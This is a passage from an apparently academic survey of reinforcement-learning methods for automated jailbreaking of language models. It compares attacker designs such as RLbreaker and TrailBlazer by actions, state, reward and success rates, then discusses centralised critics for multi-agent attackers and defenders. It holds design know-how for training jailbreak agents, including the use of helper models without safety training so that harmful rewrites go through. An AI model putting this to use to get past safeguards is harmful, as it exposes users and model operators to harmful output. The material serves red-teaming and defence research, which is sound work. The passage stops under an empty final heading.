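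The agent tried at most 0.0015% of the 672 million pairs, so it had to generalise from those to the rest. It could do this because the encoder places texts with similar meanings close together, so a success with one request raises the predictions for similar requests. When Zymet and colleagues switched to an encoder that groups meanings less well, the agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. An agent that picks from a plain list of edits can't generalise this way, because success with "shorten" doesn't help it predict whether "expand" will work.

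The main designs compare as follows.

| One action | Options at each step | What produces the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A token | about 50,000 | the agent |
| A local edit | 20, for an instruction of five phrases | fixed code |
| An edit action | 5 to 17 | a helper model |
| A request and a tactic | about 672 million | a helper model |
| A whole message | every possible text | the agent |

### What a short list costs

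With a short list, the agent decides what kind of change to make, and the helper model decides the actual words. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the next prompt is a function of the current prompt and the action, $p_{t+1} = f(p_t, a_t)$. With a helper model $H$, it is a random draw:

$$p_{t+1} \sim H(\,\cdot \mid p_t, a_t).$$

The agent can learn how well "rephrase" works on average in a given situation, but it can't choose the particular rephrasing that worked last time. Relying on averages can also lead it to choose the wrong action. Suppose rephrasing produces a prompt that scores 1 in one case out of ten and 0 otherwise, while shortening always produces a prompt that scores 0.3. An agent that maximises the average score will learn to shorten. But if only a score above 0.7 counts as a success, shortening never succeeds, while ten independent rephrasings have a 65% chance of at least one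 success.

RLbreaker partly makes up for this by saving the prompts it generates during training and starting later attacks from them. Mohammedalamen and colleagues do the same for successful prompts, and choose the starting prompt $v$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{r_v}{n_v+1} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_v+1}}.$$

Here $r_v$ is the total reward earned from that prompt so far, $n_v$ is the number of times it has served as a starting point, and $t$ is the number of episodes so far. The left-hand term favours prompts that have worked well, and the right-hand term favours prompts with few trials. A lucky wording can stay in use this way even though the policy couldn't reliably produce it again, so the system's success isn't due to the policy alone.

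The choice of helper model usually seems to make little difference. Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with a small Llama 2 model and saw little change. Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared three helpers with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and found similar results on three of their four targets. On the fourth, Qwen3-4B, a helper from the same model family did best. They used helpers without safety training because a helper that refuses to rewrite a harmful prompt stops the attack before it reaches the target.

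Wording can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In *TrailBlazer*, Yoon, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested RLbreaker against a defence that tells the target to reword every prompt before answering it. On Llama 3.2 11B, the defence raised the attack success rate from 37.2% to 91.0%. This rewording, which the agent hadn't chosen, had a larger effect than all the edits it had chosen.

The list of actions also limits what the agent can find. Yoon and colleagues compared RLbreaker with FlipAttack, which applies one fixed transformation to every request and requires no training. With up to 50 queries per request, FlipAttack had an ASR of 55.8% on Llama 3.2 11B, against 37.2% for RLbreaker, and 51.9% on GPT-oss 20B, against 4.5%. RLbreaker was slightly ahead on Qwen3-14B, with 89.7% against 86.5%. More training would be unlikely to close the gaps on Llama and GPT-oss, because none of RLbreaker's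 five actions has the helper apply FlipAttack's transformation.

### What goes into the state

The policy network needs numbers as input, so an encoder turns the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In RLbreaker, the embedding of the current prompt is the entire state. Chen and colleagues left out the target's reply to save computation, and argued that the reward would reflect the reply's quality. During an attack, the agent therefore cannot distinguish a prompt that nearly worked from one the target refused outright.

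Lin and colleagues use an embedding of 1,024 numbers and add three more: the step number, a flag for the end of the episode, and the number of the previous action. The step number is useful because the same prompt is worth more with four edits left than with one. The previous action helps the agent avoid undoing its last edit. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent without a record of its actions could edit one prompt into another and then back, so they included the history of actions in the input.

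Numbering the actions makes action 4 look closer to action 5 than to action 1, although the order of the list is arbitrary. A separate yes-or-no input for each action would avoid this.

Yoon and colleagues kept RLbreaker's actions and reward but extended the state with a memory of the last $K$ steps. For each step, the memory holds the embedding of the prompt, the reward, the action and four features of the target's reply: its length, its toxicity, how predictable its text is and whether it was a refusal. With $\phi(p_t)$ as the embedding of the current prompt and $h_{t-i}$ as the record of an earlier step, the state is

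$$s_t = [\phi(p_t),\ h_{t-1},\ \dots,\ h_{t-K}].$$

With five remembered steps, the ASR on Llama 3.2 11B rose from 37.2% to 60.3%. On GPT-oss 20B it rose from 4.5% to 74.8%.

The full system, TrailBlazer, replaces the separate records with a weighted average and learns which past steps to weight most, given the current prompt. This raised the ASR to 95.5% and 85.3%. On Llama 3.2 11B, it reached 65.4% with a single remembered step, more than the unweighted memory achieved with five. A longer input can evidently be hard to learn from if the agent has to work out for itself which parts matter.

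These results don't show how much of the gain comes from memory itself. Even one remembered step gives the agent information about the target's last reply, which RLbreaker's state leaves out. Testing a state with the latest reply but no earlier steps would have separated the effect of seeing that reply from the effect of remembering earlier steps. Yoon and colleagues also give single figures without margins of error. On Gemma 3 12B, there was almost no room for improvement because RLbreaker already succeeded on 98.7% of requests. RLbreaker also needed fewer queries per success on that model, 1.6 against TrailBlazer's 3.5.

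### Making rewards dense or sparse

RLbreaker rewards every step with the cosine similarity between the target's reply and a reference answer from a model without safety training. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, which isn't quite what an attacker wants. Without discounting, the episode from the beginning of this reference, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8, has a total reward of 1.1. An episode that scores 0.5 three times has a total of 1.5, although it never comes close to success.

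Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the change in the score $s_t$ from one prompt to the next. The intermediate scores then cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (s_t - s_{t-1}) = s_T - s_0.$$

If the original prompt scores 0.2, the uneven episode now earns 0.6 and the steady one earns 0.3. Each step still has its own reward, but the total depends only on the final result.

Ending an episode at the moment of success can make the problem worse. RLbreaker stops when the similarity exceeds 0.7, so a prompt that scores 0.75 on the first step earns 0.75 in total, while five prompts that each score 0.65 earn 3.25. Taken literally, the objective rewards a series of near misses more than a quick success. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried one possible remedy, a bonus for success. Bonuses of 10 and 20 brought no improvement on any target, but their episodes ran for a fixed number of steps, so the agent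 didn't lose later rewards by succeeding early.

Requests also differ in difficulty, so a score of 0.5 may be poor for an easy request and excellent for a hard one. Deng and colleagues generate several prompts for each input, subtract the group's average from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. Each prompt is therefore judged only against others for the same input. GRPO later used the same kind of comparison.

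Lin and colleagues also tested denser and sparser rewards on Qwen3-8B with everything else unchanged. A binary reward for success gave an ASR of 82%, and a GPT-4 score from 0 to 10 gave 88%. Successful attacks took an average of 3.1 steps with the binary reward and 2.45 with the score. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a binary reward for the absence of refusal phrases did worse than a reward for similarity to a reference answer. The binary reward was also less accurate, because a target can avoid refusing without answering the question.

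### Testing the choices one at a time

Mohammedalamen and colleagues varied each part of an RLbreaker-style attacker separately. They used four open-weight targets with 1 to 4 billion parameters, 20 harmful requests and five random seeds. A reply counted as a success if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.7 and it contained no refusal phrase. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each target, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

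| Target | Unedited requests | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The sparse reward is clearly ahead on Tiny Aya, as it is on Qwen3-4B. The first column complicates the researchers' explanation that a sparse reward fails when a target refuses too often. Unedited requests succeeded less often on Qwen3-4B than on Llama 3.2 3B, yet the sparse reward helped most on Qwen3-4B. The explanation could still hold if the agent's handwritten starting prompts work better on Qwen3-4B than plain requests do.

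Another possible reason is that the sparse reward uses almost the same test as the ASR. The dense reward gives credit for similarity below the threshold, which doesn't count toward the ASR. The comparison with unedited requests doesn't show how much the agent learned, because even random edits might have done better than no edits.

The exact form of the dense reward is uncertain. The main text defines it as the average similarity over the requests tested together, while the appendix uses the highest similarity divided by the length of the episode. An example in the appendix fits the appendix's definition better, since the attack reached a similarity of 0.93 on its 18th step but had a total reward of only 0.47. The two descriptions also differ on the state, which is an embedding of the current prompt in one and of the target's reply in the other.

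The researchers tried episodes of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps. In the abstract, they describe dense rewards and longer episodes as the main drivers of success, but neither helped on every target. Longer episodes helped only against the two Llama models, and length made almost no difference on Tiny Aya. One episode of 50 steps uses as many calls to the target as ten episodes of 5, so for the same number of calls, longer episodes allow more edits to each prompt but fewer fresh starts. If the reward is divided by the episode length, changing the length also changed the size of each reward.

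Adding five edits from earlier jailbreak research to the original five made the attacker worse on all four targets. The longer list includes the original five actions, so its best possible policy is at least as good as the shorter list's, but the agent didn't learn to use the extra actions within its training budget. Over five steps, ten actions allow 100,000 sequences instead of 3,125, and each action gets half as many trials if the agent explores evenly. Lin and colleagues' success with 17 actions doesn't contradict this result, because they didn't test a shorter list under the same conditions.

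**Learning algorithm.** The longer list of actions hurt the double deep Q-network as well as PPO. The Q-network could reuse up to 100,000 past steps from its replay buffer, but it only matched PPO. The Q-network also had 1,024 units in each hidden layer while the PPO networks had 64, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Chen and colleagues had simplified PPO further by removing its critic and using the return in place of the advantage, because they expected an inaccurate critic to do more harm than good.

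Training on 20 requests worked better than training on 5 or on all 520 in the dataset. Subtracting 1 from every dense reward made the attacker worse, especially on Qwen3-4B. When episodes have a fixed length, this lowers every return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. The drop therefore suggests that training is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, and that small differences between such systems may reflect tuning as much as design.

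## What does a centralised critic add?

An actor-critic method needs its critic only during training, so the critic can use information that the actors will lack once the system is running. Suppose two agents edit the same prompt and each sees only its own half. An independent critic for agent 1 predicts the return from agent 1's half alone. A centralised critic also receives the other half and, in some designs, the edit that agent 2 has just chosen. Each actor still chooses its edits using only its own half.

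### Training together, acting apart

Researchers call this arrangement *centralised training with decentralised execution*. In the 2024 introduction, Amato traces it to 1950s work on team decisions, in which a planner solves the problem for the whole team and then gives each member its part. Amato knows of no formal definition and counts any training that uses information or coordination the agents will lack later. Sharing network weights qualifies, as does access to the other agents' policies. Alternatively, each agent can learn and act alone, or a single controller can choose every action from everyone's information, both in training and afterwards.

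Actor-critic methods suit the arrangement because one network picks the actions and another estimates their value. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that Q-learning does not fit it so easily, because the network that estimates the values also picks the actions and so needs the same inputs in training and execution.

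### The critic in MADDPG

The method that Lowe and colleagues proposed is called MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. Each agent $i$ has its own critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which takes the actions of all $N$ agents as input. The term $x$ contains the observations of all agents and can include other facts about the state. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y)^2\big], \qquad y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N').$$

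A replay buffer supplies $x$, the actions, the reward $r_i$ and the next observations $x'$ from a recorded step. The target value $y$ is the reward plus the estimated value of the next step, discounted by $\gamma$. That estimate comes from $Q_i'$, a delayed copy of the critic, and the next actions $a_j'$ come from delayed copies of the policies. Without the delay, $y$ would shift with every update. If the reward is 0.2, the delayed critic's estimate is 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.9$, then $y = 0.92$. If the critic predicted 0.7, its squared error is 0.0484, and the update moves its prediction towards 0.92.

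Lowe and colleagues' main argument for this design is that the environment is stationary once the joint action is known, because the probability of the next state no longer depends on the policies that produced the action. In the payoff table for two editing agents, the pair (A, A) earns 1, (B, B) earns 0.6 and mismatched pairs earn nothing. A centralised critic has to learn only these four fixed numbers, whereas the value that an independent critic for agent 1 should assign to A falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as agent 2's probability of choosing A drifts from 50% to 20%.

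The argument is weaker for longer episodes, because the value of a step then includes later rewards, which depend on what the agents do next. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that both centralised and decentralised critics therefore go out of date when the policies change.

Each agent has its own critic, so the agents' rewards can conflict, and an attacker and a defender could each have a critic. Calculating $y$ requires the other agents' policies, which an operator who trains both sides has. If an opponent's policy is unknown, Lowe and colleagues' agents can learn an approximation of it from the opponent's recorded actions.

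MADDPG's actor update assumes continuous actions, which is a separate difficulty for agents that pick from a list of actions. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reports that few people still use MADDPG because newer methods often perform better, but that many of those methods have adopted its centralised critic.

### The shared value function of MAPPO

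The most widely used of these newer methods is multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested on four groups of cooperative games. Its critic is a value function $V_\phi(s)$, usually shared by all agents. It takes information about the whole state but, unlike MADDPG's critic, no actions. For a batch of $B$ samples and $n$ agents, the loss is

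$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \max\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_i^{(k)}) - \hat{R}_i\big)^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V_\phi(s_i^{(k)}),\, V_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon,\, V_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon) - \hat{R}_i\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\hat{R}_i$ is the discounted return that followed, and $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction for the same input before the update. Clipping limits how far a prediction moves at once, much as PPO does for the policy. Suppose the old prediction was 0.5, the return was 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The loss falls from 0.25 to 0.09 as the prediction rises to 0.7, and raising the prediction further does not reduce the loss.

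Yu and colleagues compared MAPPO with independent PPO (IPPO), which gives the critic only the agent's own observation. The two methods are the same if that observation already contains the whole state. This was true in their football simulator, so they reported a single result for both. MAPPO's critic would also get no extra information with two prompt editors that run in one program and read the same text.

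The benefit varied across the games with hidden information. On 22 of 23 StarCraft combat maps, the win rates of IPPO and the best version of MAPPO differed by less than four percentage points. On the remaining map, where the team has 27 units, MAPPO won 93.8% of games and IPPO 69.5%. The pattern is clearer in the card game Hanabi, where each player sees everyone's cards except their own and MAPPO's critic sees all of them. The table gives the average scores.

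| Players | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.89 | 24.00 |
| 3 | 23.77 | 23.25 |
| 4 | 23.57 | 22.52 |
| 5 | 23.04 | 20.75 |

With two players, the centralised critic's extra information made almost no difference, but the difference grew with each additional player. Most proposed red teams have only two or three agents, so the two-player result is the closer comparison.

Giving a centralised critic more input does not always improve it. On StarCraft maps with many agents, a critic that received all the agents' observations joined end to end performed poorly. The best input combined shared information with information about the individual agent and left out duplicates. If two agents edit the same prompt, joining their observations could give the critic the same 1,024-number embedding twice.

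Yu and colleagues also recommend a smaller policy clip than the usual 0.2, and no more than ten passes over each batch on difficult tasks. They suspect that smaller policy changes help because each agent disturbs the others less. When two agents clip their ratios separately, a limit of 0.2 lets them raise the probability of a pair of actions by up to 44%, compared with about 10% at 0.05.

### Who earned the reward?

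A shared reward doesn't show which agent earned it. If both agents in the payoff table choose at random with equal probability, a well-trained value function predicts the average reward, 0.4. When agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A, the reward is 0, so both agents get an advantage of −0.4, even though A is the better choice for agent 2 on average.

An older remedy, called difference rewards, compares the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken some default action. A red team could do this directly by sending the target a second prompt that leaves out the agent's edit. But each comparison costs another call to the target and the judge, for every agent at every step. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid the extra runs by asking a centralised critic for the estimate. Their method, COMA, gives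 agent $i$ the advantage

$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s, a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i}).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $h_i$ is the history of what agent $i$ has observed and done. The sum is the *counterfactual baseline*, which holds the other agents' actions fixed and averages over what agent $i$ might have done instead.

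Suppose agent 1 chooses A. If its partner also chooses A, the baseline is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$, and the advantage is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. If the partner chooses B, the baseline is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, and the advantage is $0 - 0.3 = -0.3$. Each case occurs half the time, so the average advantage of A is 0.1.

An independent critic that estimates a value for each of agent 1's own actions calculates the same figure differently. It values A at 0.5 and B at 0.3, so the average is 0.4 and the advantage of A is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, whatever the partner does. The table compares agent 1's advantage under the different critics, assuming all have learned the correct values.

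| Agent 1, agent 2 | Reward | Independent action values | Shared value function (MAPPO) | Counterfactual baseline (COMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| B, A | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| B, B | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

In all three columns, A averages 0.1 and B averages −0.1. IPPO would produce the same figures as MAPPO here, because it also subtracts its critic's prediction of 0.4 from the reward.

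The counterfactual baseline leaves the average update unchanged because it doesn't depend on the agent's own action. For any such baseline $b$,

$$\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i) = b\, \nabla \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

COMA also keeps the critic small. A network with one output for each joint action would need 10,000 outputs for four agents that each choose from ten edits. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each of the current agent's actions, so it needs only ten. Foerster and colleagues reported a significant improvement over other multi-agent actor-critic methods on StarCraft, although Amato writes that newer methods tend to outperform COMA.

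### The same average update, with more noise

The agreement between the columns is an instance of a general result. Lyu and colleagues proved that centralised and independent critics give each actor the same policy gradient on average. Once trained, the independent critic's value for an action is the centralised critic's value averaged over everything that the agent cannot see. In the payoff table,

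$$Q_1(a_1) = \mathbb{E}_{a_2}\big[Q(a_1, a_2)\big].$$

This averaging happens inside an independent critic, but over many updates of the actor when the critic is centralised. The average is the same, but individual updates are noisier with the centralised critic. When agent 1 chooses A, the counterfactual advantage is 0.5 or −0.3, with a variance of 0.16, while the independent critic's advantage is always 0.1. Lyu and colleagues proved that the variance of the gradient with a centralised critic is at least as large as with independent critics.

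Both theorems assume that the critics have converged to the true values for the current policies, that the actors have the same form in both methods, and that agents remember histories of a fixed length. Lyu and colleagues call the convergence assumption unrealistic. In practice, policies keep changing while the critics learn. If agent 2 has drifted towards B but agent 1's independent critic still holds the old values, that critic will keep pushing agent 1 towards A after B has become the better choice. A centralised critic avoids this error because its four values are still correct and agent 2's current choices determine how they are weighted. Choosing a critic therefore involves trading bias against variance.

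A centralised critic does not solve the coordination failure described earlier, in which both agents start by choosing A 30% of the time and settle on (B, B). The critic's values show that (A, A) is the best pair, but agent 1's update still averages over what agent 2 actually does, and that average favours B. Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this failure in the Climb Game, where two agents each have three actions. If both choose action 1, they earn 11, but combining actions 1 and 2 costs them 30. Against a partner who chooses at random, action 1 is worth

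$$\frac{11 - 30 + 0}{3} \approx -6.3$$

to agent 1, while action 3 is worth about 3.7. Over 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on action 3, for a reward of 5. A single controller that chose both actions found the reward of 11.

In Lyu and colleagues' larger experiments, the two kinds of critic usually performed about the same. Where they differed clearly, the centralised critic tended to be less stable. In a task where two agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the centralised critic did worse than the decentralised one when the researchers enlarged the grid from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. They attribute this to the larger number of situations the other agent could be in, because the centralised critic's values vary with each one. Agents that share all their inputs avoid this source of noise, but they still face noise from each other's choices.

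Amato's 2026 review similarly concludes that centralised critics are often no better than independent ones and sometimes worse, and that there is no simple rule for choosing between them. Amato also co-wrote the 2021 study, so the review is not separate confirmation, but Yu and colleagues' StarCraft results also support this conclusion.

### Giving the critic hidden information

The operator of a red team often controls the target as well, and could show the critic information that no attacker would see, such as the target's hidden instructions. ReMAS, the system for attacking a group of cooperating models, already used internal signals of this kind when training its attackers.

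Amato warns against replacing the agents' history with the hidden state in the critic's input. In the earlier example of two copies of a target that call for different edits, suppose a harmless test prompt would reveal which copy the attacker faces. The attacker is better off after the test, but a critic given only the identity of the copy assigns the same value before and after, because the copy hasn't changed. The critic therefore gives the attacker no credit for running the test, and the attacker may learn to guess instead.

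A critic that receives both the history and the hidden state avoids this bias. The average of its values over the possible hidden states equals the correct value of the history. Amato reports that such critics often perform best, although they add more variance to the actor's updates.

### Evidence from agents that write

Kim and colleagues tested a centralised critic directly on text with MultiPrompter, the team of agents that writes prompts for an image generator. During training, agent $i$'s critic sees both the prompt so far and the part that the next agent went on to write. Kim and colleagues trained the team with and without this extra input, and also compared agents that learn when to hand over with agents that each have a fixed share of the tokens. The table shows the average test rewards, with margins of 0.10 to 0.16.

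| | Critic without the next part | Critic with the next part |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Learned handover | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Without the extra input, the teams barely beat the single agent's 0.28. Most of the teams' advantage therefore depended on the critic, and learning when to hand over helped only with it. A competitive version, in which agents wrote rival prompts, also had a centralised critic but reached only 0.36.

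This effect is much larger than Lyu and colleagues' theorems would suggest, but the theorems don't cover this critic. In MultiPrompter, the next agent reads what the current agent wrote before adding its own part. The next part therefore depends on the current agent's action, so the argument that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged no longer applies. If an agent writes an opening that leads its partner to a good ending, the critic can attribute the reward to the ending and give the opening too little credit. The critic worked well anyway, perhaps because the reduction in noise outweighed the bias.

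The result is limited evidence about red-teaming for two other reasons. First, Kim and colleagues gave the agents a bonus during training for dividing the prompt evenly, because a single agent would otherwise often write most of it. Second, the task was to produce attractive images, where the reward is a graded score and no target model refuses.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience*, tested shared critics in a contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker was a GPT-2 model that wrote text intended to draw a toxic reply from the target. The defender, which they call a sentinel, was another GPT-2 model that added a few tokens after the attacker's text to steer the target back to a harmless reply. Both models learned by PPO, with a hate-speech classifier scoring the target's replies.

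Each model had a *value head*, the part of the network that acts as its critic. Liu and colleagues compared three designs:

- **Independent:** each model has its own encoder and its own output layers for predicting values.
- **Centralised:** both models use one encoder and one set of output layers, but each prediction still starts from one model's own text.
- **Partially shared:** each model has its own value head plus a copy of the other model's encoder. The copy processes the same text, and its weights follow the other model's instead of learning directly.

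They ran each design with five random seeds on two tasks. In text continuation, the attacker and the sentinel each added ten tokens to the opening of a film review, and the target was a GPT-2 model trained on such reviews. In instruction following, each wrote 20 tokens, and the target was a GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. To combine the two sides' results, the researchers used the score

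$$0.5\,\lvert R(y) - 1 \rvert + 0.5\,\lvert R(y^\star) \rvert,$$

where $R(y)$ is the toxicity of the target's reply without the sentinel and $R(y^\star)$ is the toxicity with it. The best possible score is 0, when the attack always works alone and the sentinel always stops it.

On text continuation, the partially shared design performed about as well overall as the independent one, though it drew slightly more toxic replies and varied less late in training. On instruction following, the attackers did about equally well under all designs, but the sentinel did clearly better with partial sharing. The researchers present these results as training curves without a table of final scores, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. They report no advantage for the centralised head, which they had expected might be unstable because one network has to predict very different values for two opponents.

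This is a weak test of centralised critics because the "centralised" head shares weights but does not take the joint action as input. The MAPPO critic in the paper's appendix does receive the other agents' actions. Liu and colleagues reasoned that only weight sharing was left to design, since both models start from the same prompt and have the same set of possible actions. But a shared vocabulary gives a critic no information about which words the other model chose.

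Even a true centralised critic would have added little in this game. The sentinel already reads everything the attacker has written. The attacker's reward is based on the target's reply without the sentinel, so the sentinel's actions don't affect it. Each model's independent critic therefore already receives the choices that affect that model's reward. The gain from partial sharing may come from useful features in the copied encoder, or from a larger value network, since the partially shared head has two encoders instead of one.

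The study also tested the sentinel as a defence. An untrained sentinel failed to stop the attacker, while a trained one brought toxicity close to zero against attackers with three different reward schemes. The method also worked with Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo as targets. A separate test used 500 harmful questions, with Llama 2 7B as the target and a larger sentinel. Toxicity was 0.16 without a sentinel, 0.11 with one trained on a fixed set of toxic prompts, and 0.09 after further training against the attacker. Correctness was 0.75, 0.62 and 0.70 respectively. Training against a learning attacker improved the sentinel on both measures, but the target's answers were still more correct without a sentinel. All the targets predate 2025.

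### When one operator runs every attacker

Foerster and colleagues give several reasons for decentralised execution. Agents may see different things, may be unable to communicate, and have a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents. None of these reasons is strong for two agents that edit one prompt in the same program, since a single network could choose both edits, and its critic would be an ordinary single-agent critic.

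Larger teams need a way to divide up the choice of joint action, because six agents with ten possible edits each have a million joint actions. If the agents choose in turn, as in the policies that Fu and colleagues tested, each decision has only ten options. This is still centralised execution, because each agent sees the earlier choices before it acts.

A critic that sees several agents' actions remains useful here, because it can divide the credit in the same order. Amato describes a family of methods that do this, including heterogeneous-agent PPO. In the payoff table with both agents at 50/50, the pair (A, A) earns 0.6 more than the average of 0.4. Agent 1's choice of A raises the expected reward from 0.4 to 0.5, and agent 2's matching choice raises it from 0.5 to 1:

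$$0.6 = 0.1 + 0.5.$$

These methods also update the agents one after another, and each update accounts for the changes made to earlier agents. If the agents see the full state, this guarantees that the team's policy does not get worse. The guarantee doesn't directly apply to attackers, which never see the target's full state.

Decentralised execution makes more sense when the red team wants to test attackers who cannot coordinate. An operator might want to know, for example, what several such outsiders could do if each controlled a different document that the target reads. Letting the agents share information during the attack would then overstate the danger. Training them with a centralised critic could also overstate it, since real outsiders may never have practised together.

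A deployed defender has to respond to the text it receives without access to the attacker's policy or next move. During training, the operator has both, and a critic for the defender can use them without making the defender depend on them once deployed. Methods such as GRPO train without a critic, so they do not have this benefit.

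## How can a method made for continuous actions train agents that pick from a list?

MADDPG comes from control problems in which an action is a number, such as the torque on a robot's joint. Its actors learn by following the critic's slope, which is how much the estimated value changes when the action changes slightly. An agent that picks from a list of edits can't change its action slightly, so it has no slope to follow. Researchers have found several ways around this, but a short list allows a simpler update that doesn't need the slope.

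### Following the critic's slope

MADDPG takes its actor update from deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a single-agent method. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) tested DDPG on more than 20 simulated physics tasks in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. An agent choosing from a list can pick the action to which the critic gives the highest value. With real-valued actions, it would have to search the whole range at every step, which Lillicrap and colleagues considered too slow. Dividing the range into a list also soon produces too many actions, since an arm with seven joints and three settings per joint already has $3^7 = 2{,}187$.

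DDPG instead trains an actor $\mu_\theta(s)$ that outputs one action directly, with no probabilities. The critic $Q(s, a)$ estimates the return of that action, and the chain rule connects the two:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\ \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)}\Big].$$

The factor $\nabla_a Q$ gives the direction the action should move, and $\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta$ gives the change in the actor's parameters that moves it that way.

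Suppose an attacker decides what fraction $x$ of a prompt the helper model should keep, and the critic's estimate is $Q(x) = 0.7 - (x - 0.8)^2$. The actor has one parameter and outputs $x = 2\theta$. At $\theta = 0.25$, $x$ is 0.5 and the slope of $Q$ is 0.6. Since $x$ rises by 2 for each unit of $\theta$, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 raises $\theta$ to 0.37 and $x$ to 0.74, and the estimated value rises from 0.61 to about 0.70.

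The critic needs data from actions close to the actor's choice to estimate the slope correctly. DDPG provides this data by adding random noise to each action during training, which fills the replay buffer with fractions such as 0.47 and 0.55.

MADDPG applies the same update to each agent $i$, using that agent's centralised critic:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\ \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big].$$

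Here $x$ again stands for the observations of all agents. The other agents' actions come from the replay buffer, but agent $i$'s recorded action is replaced by the one its current actor would choose. Lowe and colleagues note that the underlying theorem requires continuous actions.

### Nothing between "shorten" and "rephrase"

A program usually represents a choice from a list as a *one-hot* vector, with a 1 for the chosen item and 0 for the rest. If the two possible edits are "shorten" and "rephrase", their vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The vector $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies halfway between them but doesn't correspond to any edit. A designer could tell the helper model to do a little of both, but this would be a third edit with its own effect on the target, and its value needn't lie between the values of the other two.

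Choosing from a list causes two problems for the update. First, the actor has to turn its scores into a choice, and a small change in the scores usually leaves the choice the same. The derivative of the choice is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the choice switches. Second, the critic is a neural network that will produce a value and a slope even for an equal mix of two edits, $(0.5, 0.5)$, but every recorded step used one edit or the other. The data determine the critic's values only at the two ends, so its shape between them is arbitrary.

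An example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose "shorten" is worth 0.4 and "rephrase" 0.6, and let $p$ be the weight on "rephrase". If the actor chooses "rephrase" with probability $p$, the expected reward is $0.4 + 0.2p$, which has a slope of 0.2 everywhere. Now suppose the critic has learned

$$q(p) = 0.4 + 0.2p + p(1-p).$$

The extra term is zero at both ends, so the critic fits every recorded step perfectly. Its slope is $1.2 - 2p$.

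| $p$ | Critic's value | True expected reward | Critic's slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

At $p = 0.9$ the critic's slope is $-0.6$, so the actor moves away from the better edit. It settles at $p = 0.6$, where the critic predicts 0.76, which is higher than the reward from either edit. Collecting more steps wouldn't correct this error, because every new step also lies at one of the ends. The bump in this critic is made up for the example, and a real network might learn a nearly straight line instead, but the training loss would be the same.

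*Distributions as Actions* (2025) avoids the gap by treating the probabilities as the action and the random draw as part of the environment. The replay buffer then contains steps at $p = 0.9$ with an average reward of 0.58, and training on them would flatten the bump.

### Gumbel-softmax and the straight-through estimator

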